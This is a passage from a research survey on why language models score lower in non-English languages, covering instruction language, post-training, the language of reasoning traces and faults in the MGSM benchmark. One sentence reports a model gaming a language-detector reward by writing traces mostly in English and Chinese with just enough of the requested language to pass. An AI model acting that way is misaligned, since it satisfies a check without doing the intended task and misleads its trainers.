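These comparisons can be unfair if the non-English instructions are poor translations of the English ones. Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*. They specified what each instruction had to contain, had GPT-4 write it separately in each language, checked that the versions matched, and asked native speakers to polish them. They also took the test material from texts originally written in each language.

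Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters did three tasks in up to seven languages: German, Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. They replaced a difficult word with a simpler one, found the answer to a question in a passage, and labelled a review as positive or negative. The two labels for the reviews were either in English or in the language of the review. The table gives the three models' average score in per cent. A "native" instruction is in the same language as the material.

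| Task | English instruction | Native instruction | Machine-translated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler word | 40.0 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| Answer from a passage | 32.4 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| Reviews, English labels | 89.1 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Reviews, native labels | 72.9 | 75.0 | 70.7 |

English instructions did clearly better on the passage task, while native-language instructions did slightly better on the synonym task. On the review task, instructions worked better when they were in the same language as the labels. When the native-language instructions were machine-translated, English did better on the synonym task too. In Japanese, for example, the translation dropped the "a" in "a simpler synonym", so models listed several synonyms and scored badly. Part of the advantage that earlier studies found for English instructions may come from translation errors like this.

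The passage task provides the best evidence for the hypothesis. The models had to copy the answer from the passage and write nothing else. They added text that wasn't in the passage in 55.5% of responses with native instructions and 36.8% with English ones. In Spanish and Japanese, native instructions also led the models to say more often that the passage didn't contain the answer, although it always did. They sometimes found the answer they had missed when the instruction was in English, so they were able to read the passage. They evidently followed English instructions more closely.

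Instruction tuning may not be the reason, though. Enomoto and colleagues also tested the base versions of the three models, and two of them did better on the passages when the instructions were in English. That advantage can only have come from pretraining. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt reduced the differences for the instruction-tuned models, as we would expect if much of the difficulty was in recognising what kind of answer to give.

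*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage in writing the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, in English. The researchers combined ready-made components into 1,000 system prompts and tested them on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The questions covered maths, general knowledge and moral judgement, and were in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. With English system prompts, average accuracy was slightly lower than with prompts in the language of the question, and it varied more between languages. The difference was small enough that the researchers still thought English prompts could be worth using for convenience.

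The language of the instruction may matter even less with a stronger model. Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 translate four Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese, with instructions in Spanish, Chinese or English. The instruction language made a negligible difference to automatic scores and to grades from two professional translators. But four editorials is a very small sample, and all three languages have plenty of training text.

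Averages can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Imperative Interference* (2026) tested how closely four models followed the same instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Three did best in English, but Mistral did best in Mandarin and worst in English. Spanish instructions lowered adherence by 13.8% for Claude Haiku and raised it by 8.5% for Mistral. A single instruction could work every time in one language and never in another, and which language worked better could vary by model. In one case, the Mandarin translator had put a key word in bold, which cleared up an ambiguity in the English. Because of such accidents, it is risky to draw conclusions from comparing one prompt in two languages.

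The evidence therefore supports the prediction only moderately. The language of the instruction can matter a good deal, but English isn't reliably the best choice, and the comparisons cover very few under-trained languages, where the hypothesis should apply most.

### Post-training in 101 languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, October 2026) is the best test of whether post-training widens the gap. It compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models, using 23 pairs from six families, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and TinyAya, a small model that Cohere designed to cover many languages.

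Their test, MultiBLiMP, contains 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The two sentences in a pair differ in one ending, as in "the points system acts as a guide" and "the points system act as a guide". Chen and Jumelet asked about each pair in four ways:

- **Direct:** they measured how probable the model found each sentence, and counted the pair as correct if the grammatical one was more probable.
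- **English cue:** they did the same after a line in English, such as "The following is a sentence in German."
- **Native cue:** they put that line in the language of the sentences.
- **Explicit question:** they asked the model in English which sentence was grammatically correct, and told it to reply only with 1 or 2.

Only the explicit question requires the model to follow an instruction. Guessing gets 50% with every method.

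The table gives averages for the largest model in each family, in per cent. Chen and Jumelet group the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl. The figures for the explicit question are calculated from the gaps Chen and Jumelet report between it and the direct method.

| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Direct: base | Direct: post-trained | Question: base | Question: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
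| Lowest | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 57.9 | 56.2 |
| Middle | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 67.3 |
| High | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 80.1 | 80.6 |
| Highest | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 83.7 | 85.2 |

Post-training lowered direct accuracy in every group. The loss was 2.8 points in the lowest group and 3.3 in the highest, which makes it look as if the best-covered languages suffered slightly more. But a model that scores 65.3% on a test with two choices has only 15.3 points above guessing to lose. Measured against that, the loss is

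$$\frac{65.3 - 62.5}{65.3 - 50} \approx 18\%$$

for the lowest group and

$$\frac{97.9 - 94.5}{97.9 - 50} \approx 7\%$$

for the highest. (Chen and Jumelet calculate this separately for each language and leave out languages at or below chance. For the largest Gemma 3 model, they get 20.6% and 7.1%.)

The results for individual sentence pairs support this. In the largest Gemma 4 model, 14.5% of all pairs went from right to wrong after post-training, while 2.9% went from wrong to right. Most of the lost pairs were ones where the base model had scored the two sentences similarly, and low-resource languages have more of those. But even among pairs where the base model had been equally confident, the odds of a loss were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the lowest-resource group than in the highest, depending on the family. So post-training seems to damage a model's grammar more in languages with little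 text.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Chen and Jumelet gave base models the plain sentences but put the sentences for post-trained models in a chat format, so some of the loss could come from the format. With the direct method, the post-trained version did better than the base version in four of the 23 pairs, all Qwen models. With the native cue, the base version did better in all 23. The lowest group also includes languages such as Hittite and Warlpiri, and some languages in it have only a dozen or so sentence pairs, but leaving out the smallest sets made little difference to the result for the largest Gemma 3 model.

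The loss also varied greatly between model families. Averaged over all languages, it was 9.5 points for the largest Gemma 4 model and 1.0 for the largest Qwen3.5 model. Their developers haven't published enough about post-training to explain the difference, but the loss is evidently avoidable.

The explicit question tests the hypothesis more directly. Post-training raised accuracy on it by 1.5 points in the highest group, where languages are well covered, and lowered it by 1.6 points in the lowest. The gap between the two groups grew from 25.9 points to 29.0, as the hypothesis predicts.

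Chen and Jumelet interpret the low-resource results differently. They describe the gap between direct accuracy and accuracy on the explicit question as mainly a problem in high-resource languages, because models have learned too little grammar in the others for the gap to be large. This is right in percentage points, but as a share of the post-trained models' accuracy above chance, the gap is about 21% in the highest-resource group and 50% in the lowest. The base models already lost 49% in the lowest group, so post-training can't have caused much of that loss, but it didn't reduce it either. In the highest group, post-training reduced the loss from 30% to 21%.

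The cues give the hypothesis little support. Over all 101 languages, the largest post-trained models averaged 78.3% with no cue, 80.1% with the English cue and 80.6% with the native one, so most of the benefit came from naming the language, whichever language the cue was in. Native cues helped most in languages with little text. Among languages with a properly translated cue, they added 2.8 points over the direct method in the group with the least text. If the models responded mainly to English, they should have done better with the English cue than with the native one, but on average they did slightly worse. However, the cue only describes the sentence and contains no instruction, so this is weaker evidence about instructions than it might seem.

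### The share of the gap

On the explicit question, the gap between the best- and worst-covered languages was 25.9 points in the base models and 29.0 points after post-training. As a rough estimate, post-training therefore accounts for about 3 points, or a tenth, of the final gap. With the direct method, the gap in points was about the same before and after post-training.

Grammar and maths are different tasks, and Swahili isn't one of the 101 languages, but the maths results leave a similar amount of room for weak instruction training as a cause of errors. The misreadings that Kang and Kim counted leave only 17% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers to be explained by weak instruction training, arithmetic mistakes and everything else. For gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model, they leave 58%, so weak instruction training could explain a much larger share of its errors.

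*IndicIFEval* (2026) gave models instructions that a program can check, in English and 14 Indian languages. Performance in Hindi approached the English level, while other languages lagged further behind. The gaps were smaller for larger models and for models that reasoned before answering. Models mostly obeyed instructions about structure and formatting but had much more trouble with instructions to use particular words. A model that didn't recognise instructions in a language should fail at both, so much of the remaining problem is probably difficulty writing the language.

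Weak instruction training probably explains about a tenth of the gap on short-answer tests in under-trained languages, and is unlikely to explain most of it. It can matter more in languages that a model knows fairly well from pretraining, especially when the task requires a strict format or a full response in the user's language. In those cases, a few dozen training examples in other languages may fix much of the problem, but in Icelandic the same training only made Llama 2's nonsensical output look more fluent.

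## The language in which a model reasons

Translating a prompt into English usually changes both the language of the question and the language in which the model writes its reasoning steps. Researchers can test each separately, because a model can read a question in Swahili and reason in English, or the reverse.

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* included an early test of this in 2022. The researchers gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM a few solved examples, with the solutions either in the language of the question or in English, and the models wrote their own solutions in the same language as the examples. The table gives average percentage accuracy on MGSM across eleven languages, including English. For the last column, the researchers also translated the questions into English with Google Translate.

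| Model | No working | Working in the question's language | Working in English | Translated question, English working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.7 | 26.4 | 31.6 | 45.6 |
| PaLM | 18.6 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

Writing out reasoning steps mattered much more than the language they were in. Compared with reasoning in the problem's language, reasoning in English raised GPT-3's score by 5.2 points and PaLM's by 3.2 on average, and both models' scores by a little over 9 points in Swahili. PaLM, however, solved more Thai problems when it reasoned in Thai.

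### The pivot inside the reasoning trace

GPT-3 and PaLM reasoned in English because the examples in their prompts did. Most reasoning models now do so without being prompted to, and often begin by restating the question in English.

Very little training can teach a model to reason in English when the question is in another language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studied s1, a family of models made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on 1,000 English reasoning traces. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 answered in the language of the question, even when its prompt included examples worked out in English. Afterwards, at least 92.5% of the sentences in its traces were entirely in English when the questions were in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese.

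In most of the other sentences, s1 quoted a phrase from the question and discussed it in English. For example, one Japanese problem involves a robe that takes two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white. The model quoted the Japanese phrase about the white fibre, worked out that "half" referred to the blue, and considered a different Japanese wording that would have changed the answer. So the model can return to the original question as it reasons, which it can't do in two-step self-translation.

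Users may not notice any of this. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that two larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote their reasoning trace and final answer in different languages in over 90% of cases. The trace was usually in English and the answer in the user's language.

Reasoning for longer in English also helps with questions in other languages. Raising the limit on the reasoning trace from 500 to 8,000 tokens improved the 14B version of s1 by 9.4 points on MGSM, averaged over the ten languages other than English, but improved the 1.5B version by only 1.8. In Swahili, the 14B version scored 55.6% with the higher limit, compared with 40.4% for the Qwen2.5 model it was built from, even though the extra training that produced s1 was all in English.

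### Forcing the trace into the user's language

Researchers have made models reason in languages other than English to measure what reasoning in English contributes. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open models in 11 languages. One was Distilled-R1-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1 model.

Telling this model which language to reason in was often not enough. When it was given French questions from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, and told to think in French, it reasoned in English about 97% of the time. When it was given Japanese questions and told to think in Japanese, it reasoned mostly in Chinese.

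A model can be made to reason in a requested language by writing the first sentence of its trace in that language, such as the Swahili for "By request, I will start thinking in Swahili". With Distilled-R1-32B, this raised the share of AIME traces in the requested language from 46.3% to 97.9%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. Skywork-OR1-32B's accuracy fell from 44.8% to 29.6%. On the much easier MGSM, Distilled-R1-32B gained 1.5 points and Skywork lost 3.5. Harder problems need longer traces, which probably gives a model more chances to make a mistake in a language it reasons in badly.

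Tam and colleagues used a similar method on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems that they translated with Google Translate. The table gives average accuracy for four models, in per cent.

| Language of the question | Working in English | Working in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7 | 85.9 |
| Russian | 86.7 | 81.6 |
| Korean | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Spanish | 88.0 | 72.5 |
| Telugu | 70.0 | 46.2 |
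| Swahili | 57.4 | 25.9 |

These comparisons keep the question in its original language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* went further and tested the 14B s1 model on MGSM with every combination of 11 question languages and 11 working languages. Four of the results separate the two effects for Swahili:

| | Working in Swahili | Working in English |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili question | 44.4 | 59.6 |
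| English question | 84.0 | 94.4 |

There are 50 points between the worst combination and the best. Averaging over the two orders in which one could make the changes, as Kang and colleagues did with the Shapley value, gives

$$\text{question: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(84.0 - 44.4) + (94.4 - 59.6)\big] = 37.2$$

$$\text{working: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(59.6 - 44.4) + (94.4 - 84.0)\big] = 12.8$$

The language of the question matters about three times as much as the language of the reasoning, though translation errors in MGSM probably account for some of the 37.2 points. The model solved 84% of the problems while reasoning in Swahili when they were given in English. It can evidently reason fairly well in Swahili, despite being trained to reason only in English.

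The model gained 15.2 points on Swahili questions by working in English, but only 1.2 points on German questions. The Swahili gain is also good evidence of unused ability, because the model had no outside help in understanding the questions.

Working in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much compute as working in French, probably because the tokenizer splits Swahili into more pieces. With a fixed limit on tokens, a Swahili reasoning trace has room for fewer steps.

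### How reinforcement learning favours English

A model can come to reason in English even if all its training questions are in another language and no one rewards English. The usual training method for reasoning models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

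$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The model becomes more likely to write the words in that attempt if $A_i$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Ukrainian problem. Seven are in Ukrainian, and three of those are right. The eighth drifts into English and is also right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right attempt gets $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$. The Ukrainian attempts add up to $3 - 4 = -1$ and the English one to $+1$. The model therefore becomes a little more likely to use English, even though the reward doesn't depend on language. It then makes more attempts in English, and the shift continues as long as those succeed more often than the Ukrainian ones.

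*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports this in Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers trained on grade-school maths problems in Ukrainian. The traces switched to English fairly abruptly, between about the 100th and 250th training steps. By the end, the share of Ukrainian words had fallen from 82.9% to 0.3%, and accuracy had risen from 53.8% to 70.9%. When they trained the same model on Chinese or Japanese problems, its traces stayed in those languages.

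Harder problems made the model more likely to switch away from Korean. After training on easy Korean problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reasoning traces were still 94.0% Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%.

If this explanation is right, a model that rarely tries English should not switch to it. The researchers tested this by making Llama's word choices less random during training. Its traces stayed 81.2% Ukrainian, and its accuracy still rose to 65.6%. So about 12 of the 17 points it had gained before did not require the switch to English, which added roughly five more. Rewarding the model for using Ukrainian also prevented the switch, again with a smaller gain in accuracy.

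### Training models to reason in other languages

The models in the forcing experiments had been trained to reason mostly in English or Chinese, so they were at a disadvantage in other languages. In 2026, researchers trained models to reason in the other languages first, and the models lost much less accuracy.

In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) translated about 500,000 English examples with long reasoning traces into five languages. For each language, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on questions and answers in that language, one with the translated traces and the other with the original English traces. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five tests of maths, science, general knowledge and programming. The last column is for a modified version of the copy trained on translated traces.

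| Language | Trace in the same language | Trace in English | Same language, with layers from an English model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 71.6 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 69.1 |

English traces are still better, but only by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Most of the difference comes from AIME, where the gap was 5 to 7 points in four of the languages and 12 in Swahili. Lasbordes and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained the same base model on far less data and found an average AIME gap of about 19 points across nine languages. On a corrected version of MGSM, the Swahili model scored 93.2% when it reasoned in Swahili and 89.7% when it reasoned in English.

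Both Swahili copies had also had a lot of practice reading Swahili. A third copy, trained only on the English examples, averaged just 38.0% on the Swahili tests. Even for the two Swahili copies, reading Swahili lowered scores more than reasoning in it did. The model that reasons in Swahili scored 5.5 points higher on average when given the questions in English.

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference using reinforcement learning on nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. Correct answers earned a bonus for reasoning in English in some training runs, and for reasoning in the language of the question in others. In languages the models had trained on, the English bonus produced better results, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. These averages probably understate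 the disadvantage of reasoning in under-trained languages, because the researchers left out cases where a model almost never reasoned in the question's language to begin with.

It is also hard to be sure that a model reasons in the requested language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a model trained with a reward for using the requested language, as judged by an automatic detector. The model often wrote poor traces full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the requested language to pass the detector. Some of the small differences in accuracy may therefore come from traces that are partly in English.

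### Practice or fluency

There are two main explanations for why a model does better when it reasons in English. It may have learned to reason mostly from English reasoning traces, and so be better at it in English. Or it may write other languages badly and make errors that spoil later reasoning steps.

Spanish helps to separate them, because models usually write it well. In the tests by Tam and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on traces from R1 scored 80.2% on Spanish questions when it worked in English, but only 46.8% when it worked in Spanish. QwQ-32B scored 92.2% and 93.2%. Llama's pretraining included plenty of Spanish, so a lack of practice at reasoning in Spanish seems more likely than a general inability to write it. (The training on R1's traces, mostly in English and Chinese, may also have damaged its Spanish.)

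The last column of the table from Lasbordes and colleagues also supports lack of practice as the explanation. The researchers replaced a block of middle layers in each model with the same layers from their English-trained model, without any further training. In the French model, replacing layers 13 to 22 of 36 closed 89% of the gap with reasoning in English, although the traces stayed in French. If badly written French had been the main problem, replacing the middle layers should not have helped so much.

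The researchers also tried layers from their German and Chinese models, but these didn't help the French model. They conclude that the benefit is specific to English. But only the English model learned from original traces. The others learned from machine translations made in short pieces, so the English layers may be better because their training text was better.

Poor translations may also have caused the problem in other work. In *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026), developers translated 30% of their model's English training traces into Korean and saw little improvement. They suspected that the translations were unnatural, and settled on a model that reasons in English and answers in Korean.

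Fluency seems to matter more in Swahili, where the English layers closed only 60% of the average gap and the model remained about 9 points behind on AIME. Practice therefore probably explains most of English's advantage over languages that a model writes well, while poorer writing in under-trained languages adds to the advantage.

### What users lose

Qi and colleagues argue that a trace is useful for overseeing a model only if the user can read it. Being able to read the trace matters most when the model is wrong. Kang and Kim found that models often express doubt about a question's meaning in the trace and then give a confident answer. A Swahili speaker who can't read English would miss the doubt in an English trace and see only the confident answer.

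One model can get more maths problems right in a language than another without explaining them better, and for a student the explanation may matter more than the answer. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B model to explain maths problems in Swahili, rewarding it for right answers and for working that resembled a Swahili solution. On a Swahili test translated by people, the model got 79.2% right and GPT-4o got 68.0%, partly because GPT-4o often put extra characters around the answer. But two Swahili-speaking researchers compared the solutions without knowing which model had written them, and they preferred GPT-4o's overall.

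### What direct prompting now measures

When a typical reasoning model is prompted directly in an under-trained language, it already translates the prompt into a better-trained language in its reasoning trace. Comparing direct prompting with self-translation, in which the model first translates the prompt in a separate step, therefore shows only whether the separate step works better than translating within the trace.

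The gains from the 2023 self-translation experiment are a poor guide to current models because direct prompting in that experiment mostly gave the models no chance to translate. A reasoning model that gains nothing from self-translation may still misread Telugu, since it can make the same mistake with direct prompting and with self-translation.

Lundin and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models made their output three to six times longer but raised accuracy in Swahili only slightly. In several of the models, a smaller share of the output was in Swahili, probably because the reasoning traces were partly in English. Other models, including Magistral-Small and Command A+, were trained to reason in the user's language, according to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026). Asking these models to reason in English could still reveal ability that direct prompting misses.

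An evaluator therefore needs to record the language of the reasoning trace as well as the language of the prompt. If the test also exists in English, running all four combinations of prompt and trace language, as in the Swahili example with s1, shows how much of a low score comes from reading the question and how much from reasoning about it.

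## Test errors that look like language gaps

A difference between a model's scores in two languages means little unless the test is equally sound in both. MGSM, the source of many of the results so far, turned out to be less sound in some languages than in others.

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) gave the test to eleven models. Eight did worse in French than in Swahili, although all of them had surely seen far more French in training. GPT-5, for example, scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. These results led the researchers, who work at Google and include one of MGSM's creators, to examine the test more closely.

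### Mistranslated questions

The professional translators who produced MGSM made some subtle mistakes. One English problem says that a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". The German version says that each additional glass costs 60% of the price. For 16 glasses, the English comes to $64 (eight at $5 and eight at $3), while the German comes to $50 (one at $5 and fifteen at $3). The answer key follows the English, so a model that answers the German version correctly is marked wrong.

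Another German question asks how many girls are in the girl scouts, while the English original asks how many are not. Other translations changed "round" to "round up" and "5 less" to "5 times less". One changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models inferred the intended day and answered correctly, so the researchers found that mistake only by reading the question.

Some of the English originals were faulty too, and the researchers changed 22 of the 250. In one, the answer key is right only if a woman earns 30% less than a man, but in the question he earns 30% more than she does, which isn't the same. Another is about how many fish two people caught, and it counts starfish as fish. Faults like these can lower scores in every language, so they don't necessarily create a gap between languages.

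Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations by giving every question to several models. If most of the strong models failed a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again and Gemini checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. The models then tried the new version. If they still failed, the researchers repeated the process or, if the English question was ambiguous, reworded the English.

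This is much cheaper than having people check everything, but it favours high scores. The researchers kept revising questions until strong models could answer them, so the procedure itself partly explains those models' near-perfect results. Besides fixing bad translations, the revisions could have hidden a real weakness in a language. The new translations also come from a language model, and other models may find them easier than text written by a person. However, the mistakes described above are real, and the test's other main fault is unrelated to this procedure.

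### Correct answers marked wrong

The models wrote out their working and then a final number, which a short program called a parser had to find. The researchers first used the parser from Kaggle, a site that hosts AI benchmarks. This parser keeps the text after the word for "answer", deletes any commas, takes the last number it finds, and treats a dot as a decimal point. If the number has a dot, the parser drops any zeros at the end.

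Suppose the right answer is 2000 and a model ends its French solution with "Réponse : 2.000". This is correct, because French writers may use a dot or a space to separate thousands. But the parser deletes commas and not dots, so it reads 2.000 as a decimal and returns 2. If an English solution ends in "2,000", the parser removes the comma and returns 2000. The French answer is therefore marked wrong, even though the model did the same maths in both languages.

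The table shows what happens to several ways of writing an answer. The new parser, which Peter and colleagues wrote, removes two zeros after a final comma or dot and then deletes all remaining separators. (This works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number.)

| Written answer | Meaning | Kaggle parser | New parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (English) | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 (French) | 2000 | 2 | 2000 |
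| 2 000 (French) | 2000 | 000 | 2000 |
| 18.00 (English) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 18,00 (French) | 18 | 1800 | 18 |

Bengali has its own digits, in which 18 is ১৮. Models often answered in these digits, but the Kaggle scoring didn't convert them. When the researchers improved the parser and converted the digits, Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali on the original questions rose from 45.2% to 86.4%. The model would have seemed bad at Bengali to anyone who saw only the first score.

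### What remained after the corrections

The new parser raised GPT-5's French score by 10.0 points, and the corrected questions raised it by another 8.4. Its English score rose by 2.0 points, so the gap between the two languages fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

The next table gives the gap between English and two other languages, in percentage points, before and after both corrections. A negative number means the model did better in the other language than in English.

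| Model | French: before | French: after | Swahili: before | Swahili: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | -0.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

For each of the first three models, scores varied by at most 2.0 points across the eleven languages, and none of the three did best in English. But GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 81.2% in Swahili, against 99.6% in English. This gap is mostly real, unlike the model's French gap, which came mostly from a fault in the test.

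The strongest models get nearly everything right on the corrected test, which leaves almost no room for a difference between languages to appear. Their tiny gaps therefore don't show that they work equally well in every language. Models may have seen the English questions in training. That would tend to widen the gap, but it can't explain why the corrections narrowed it.

### Gains from translation that come from the test

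An evaluator who tested GPT-5 on the original French questions and then on the English ones, as a reference translation, would have seen its score rise from 80.0% to 97.6%. Nearly all of that 17.6-point gap came from errors in the test, but the evaluator might naturally have concluded that direct prompting in French was hiding ability.

A reference translation removes both faults, since the answer key matches the English question and the parser expects English number formatting. Self-translation removes fewer of the mistranslations, because a model that faithfully translates the German problem about glasses reproduces the wrong question in English. But a model that answers in English writes 2,000 instead of 2.000, so self-translation can raise its score even if its French answer was right. The argument that self-translation adds no new information doesn't rule this out, because it depends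 on the scoring treating both answers alike.

Small gains on MGSM should therefore be interpreted with some caution. Elhady and colleagues found that two Qwen2.5 models gained little more than 2 points from self-translation. In the Google tests, the better parser alone raised the average over the eleven languages by 1.3 points for GPT-5 and 4.0 for Gemma 3 27B. A parser fault could in principle produce gains as large as those from self-translation, depending on how Elhady and colleagues extracted the answers.

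The large gains in Swahili are much less likely to come from test errors. The two corrections narrowed the gap between Swahili and English by 1.2 to 6.0 points across the eleven models. Qwen3-4B gained almost 59 points from a reference translation, and most of that gain must have another cause, even if the problems it attempted have all the same faults.

Other tests have similar problems, and a fault of this kind may also explain the strangely low Korean score that Wu and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that models did consistently worse on machine-translated questions that contained translation errors, even after controlling for whether the model got the English version right and whether the English itself was faulty.

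The effect can be larger when a model must use tools to complete a task, because one wrong detail may make the expected result impossible to reach. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) revises the Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese translations of GAIA, a test of web research and tool use. Models scored 20.7 points higher on average on the revised tasks, according to LILT's *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance*. The remaining gap from English was about 3% in the best case but still substantial in many others.

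All three researchers work at LILT, a translation company with an interest in showing that cheap translation is inadequate. Besides fixing errors, the revision also adapted tasks to the local culture and adjusted their difficulty, so some of the 20.7 points may come from easier tasks.

### Maths problems that native speakers checked

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* provides a better test of how much of the gap is real. It turns 100 English maths problems into templates, in which a program can change the names and numbers. Native speakers translated the templates into 14 other languages with help from language models, and adapted currencies and units. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried 20 versions of each problem. People reviewed every template on which it made a mistake and corrected only the faulty ones, which avoids the main weakness of the MGSM corrections.

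In Icelandic, models' average scores differed by more than a point between the machine translations and the checked versions. Switching the English problems from imperial to metric units made almost no difference, so unfamiliar units don't explain the gaps.

The researchers tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning mode | English | Average of the other 14 | Lowest score |
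|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | on | 98.0 | 94.7 | 90.2 (Marathi) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | on | 97.5 | 89.3 | 66.2 (Marathi) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | off | 93.7 | 76.9 | 35.7 (Marathi) |
| Qwen3 4B | on | 94.8 | 87.1 | 74.0 (Icelandic) |
| Olmo 3 7B | on | 95.5 | 72.0 | 29.4 (Estonian) |

Large gaps between languages remain on carefully checked problems, at least in smaller models. Olmo 3, whose pretraining data was about 90% English, does slightly better than Qwen3 4B in English but far worse in the other languages.

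To separate the causes, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the answers. If $\pi$ is the probability of a right answer, its main terms are

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = 0.02 + 1.77\,s + 0.77\,r + 0.67\,t - 0.25\,d + \dots$$

Here $s$ is the size of the language model, $r$ is how many pages the language has in Common Crawl, and $d$ is how far its grammar is from English. All three are in standard deviations from the average, with size and pages on a logarithmic scale. The value of $t$ is 1 if reasoning mode is on and 0 if it is off. The dots stand for combinations of these factors and for adjustments for individual models, languages and problems.

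One standard deviation in $r$ is about a sevenfold difference in the number of pages. An average-sized model without reasoning gets about 50% of the problems right in an average language. In a language with a seventh as many pages, the formula gives about 32%.

Larger models depend less on how much text a language has. A sevenfold increase in pages multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 for an average-sized model, but by about 1.7 for a model 3.6 times as large. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since large models have little room to improve in English, but about 70% of the difference remained when the researchers left out every model that scored 90% or more in English. Reasoning mode also narrowed the gap.

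Neither clearly helped with distance from English. Distant languages also tend to need more tokens per word, so part of the effect of distance may come from the tokenizer rather than grammar.

Even this test has scoring problems. Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model, scored 22.7% in English and averaged 58.5% in the other languages, but English is unlikely to be its worst language. The scoring counted any response without a readable final answer as wrong, so the model may have lost points by failing to follow the English formatting instruction. Formatting failures probably add to some of the other gaps, including the one in Marathi.

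### The same questions about passages in 18 languages

Maths problems are short and use a limited vocabulary. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested whether models understand whole articles, varying only the article's language. The questions, the instructions and the models' answers were always in English. This rules out difficulty writing the language and most of the effect of weak instruction training.

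The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators work in unusually many languages. The main comparison covered 150 articles and five models from mid-2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

The main result comes from questions that required some inference, with each answer scored from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. Scores averaged 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 lower across 16 other languages, a drop of about 17%. All five models did worse without the English text, by amounts ranging from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5.

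But the models also scored 0.061 lower with Portuguese articles, and they surely read Portuguese well. The scoring probably causes much of that difference. If the reference answer is "rain ruined their harvest", the answer "rain destroyed their crops" shares only two of its four words and scores 0.5. A model that reads the English article can reuse its wording, which the reference answer is likely to share, while a model that reads the Portuguese article has to choose its own English words.

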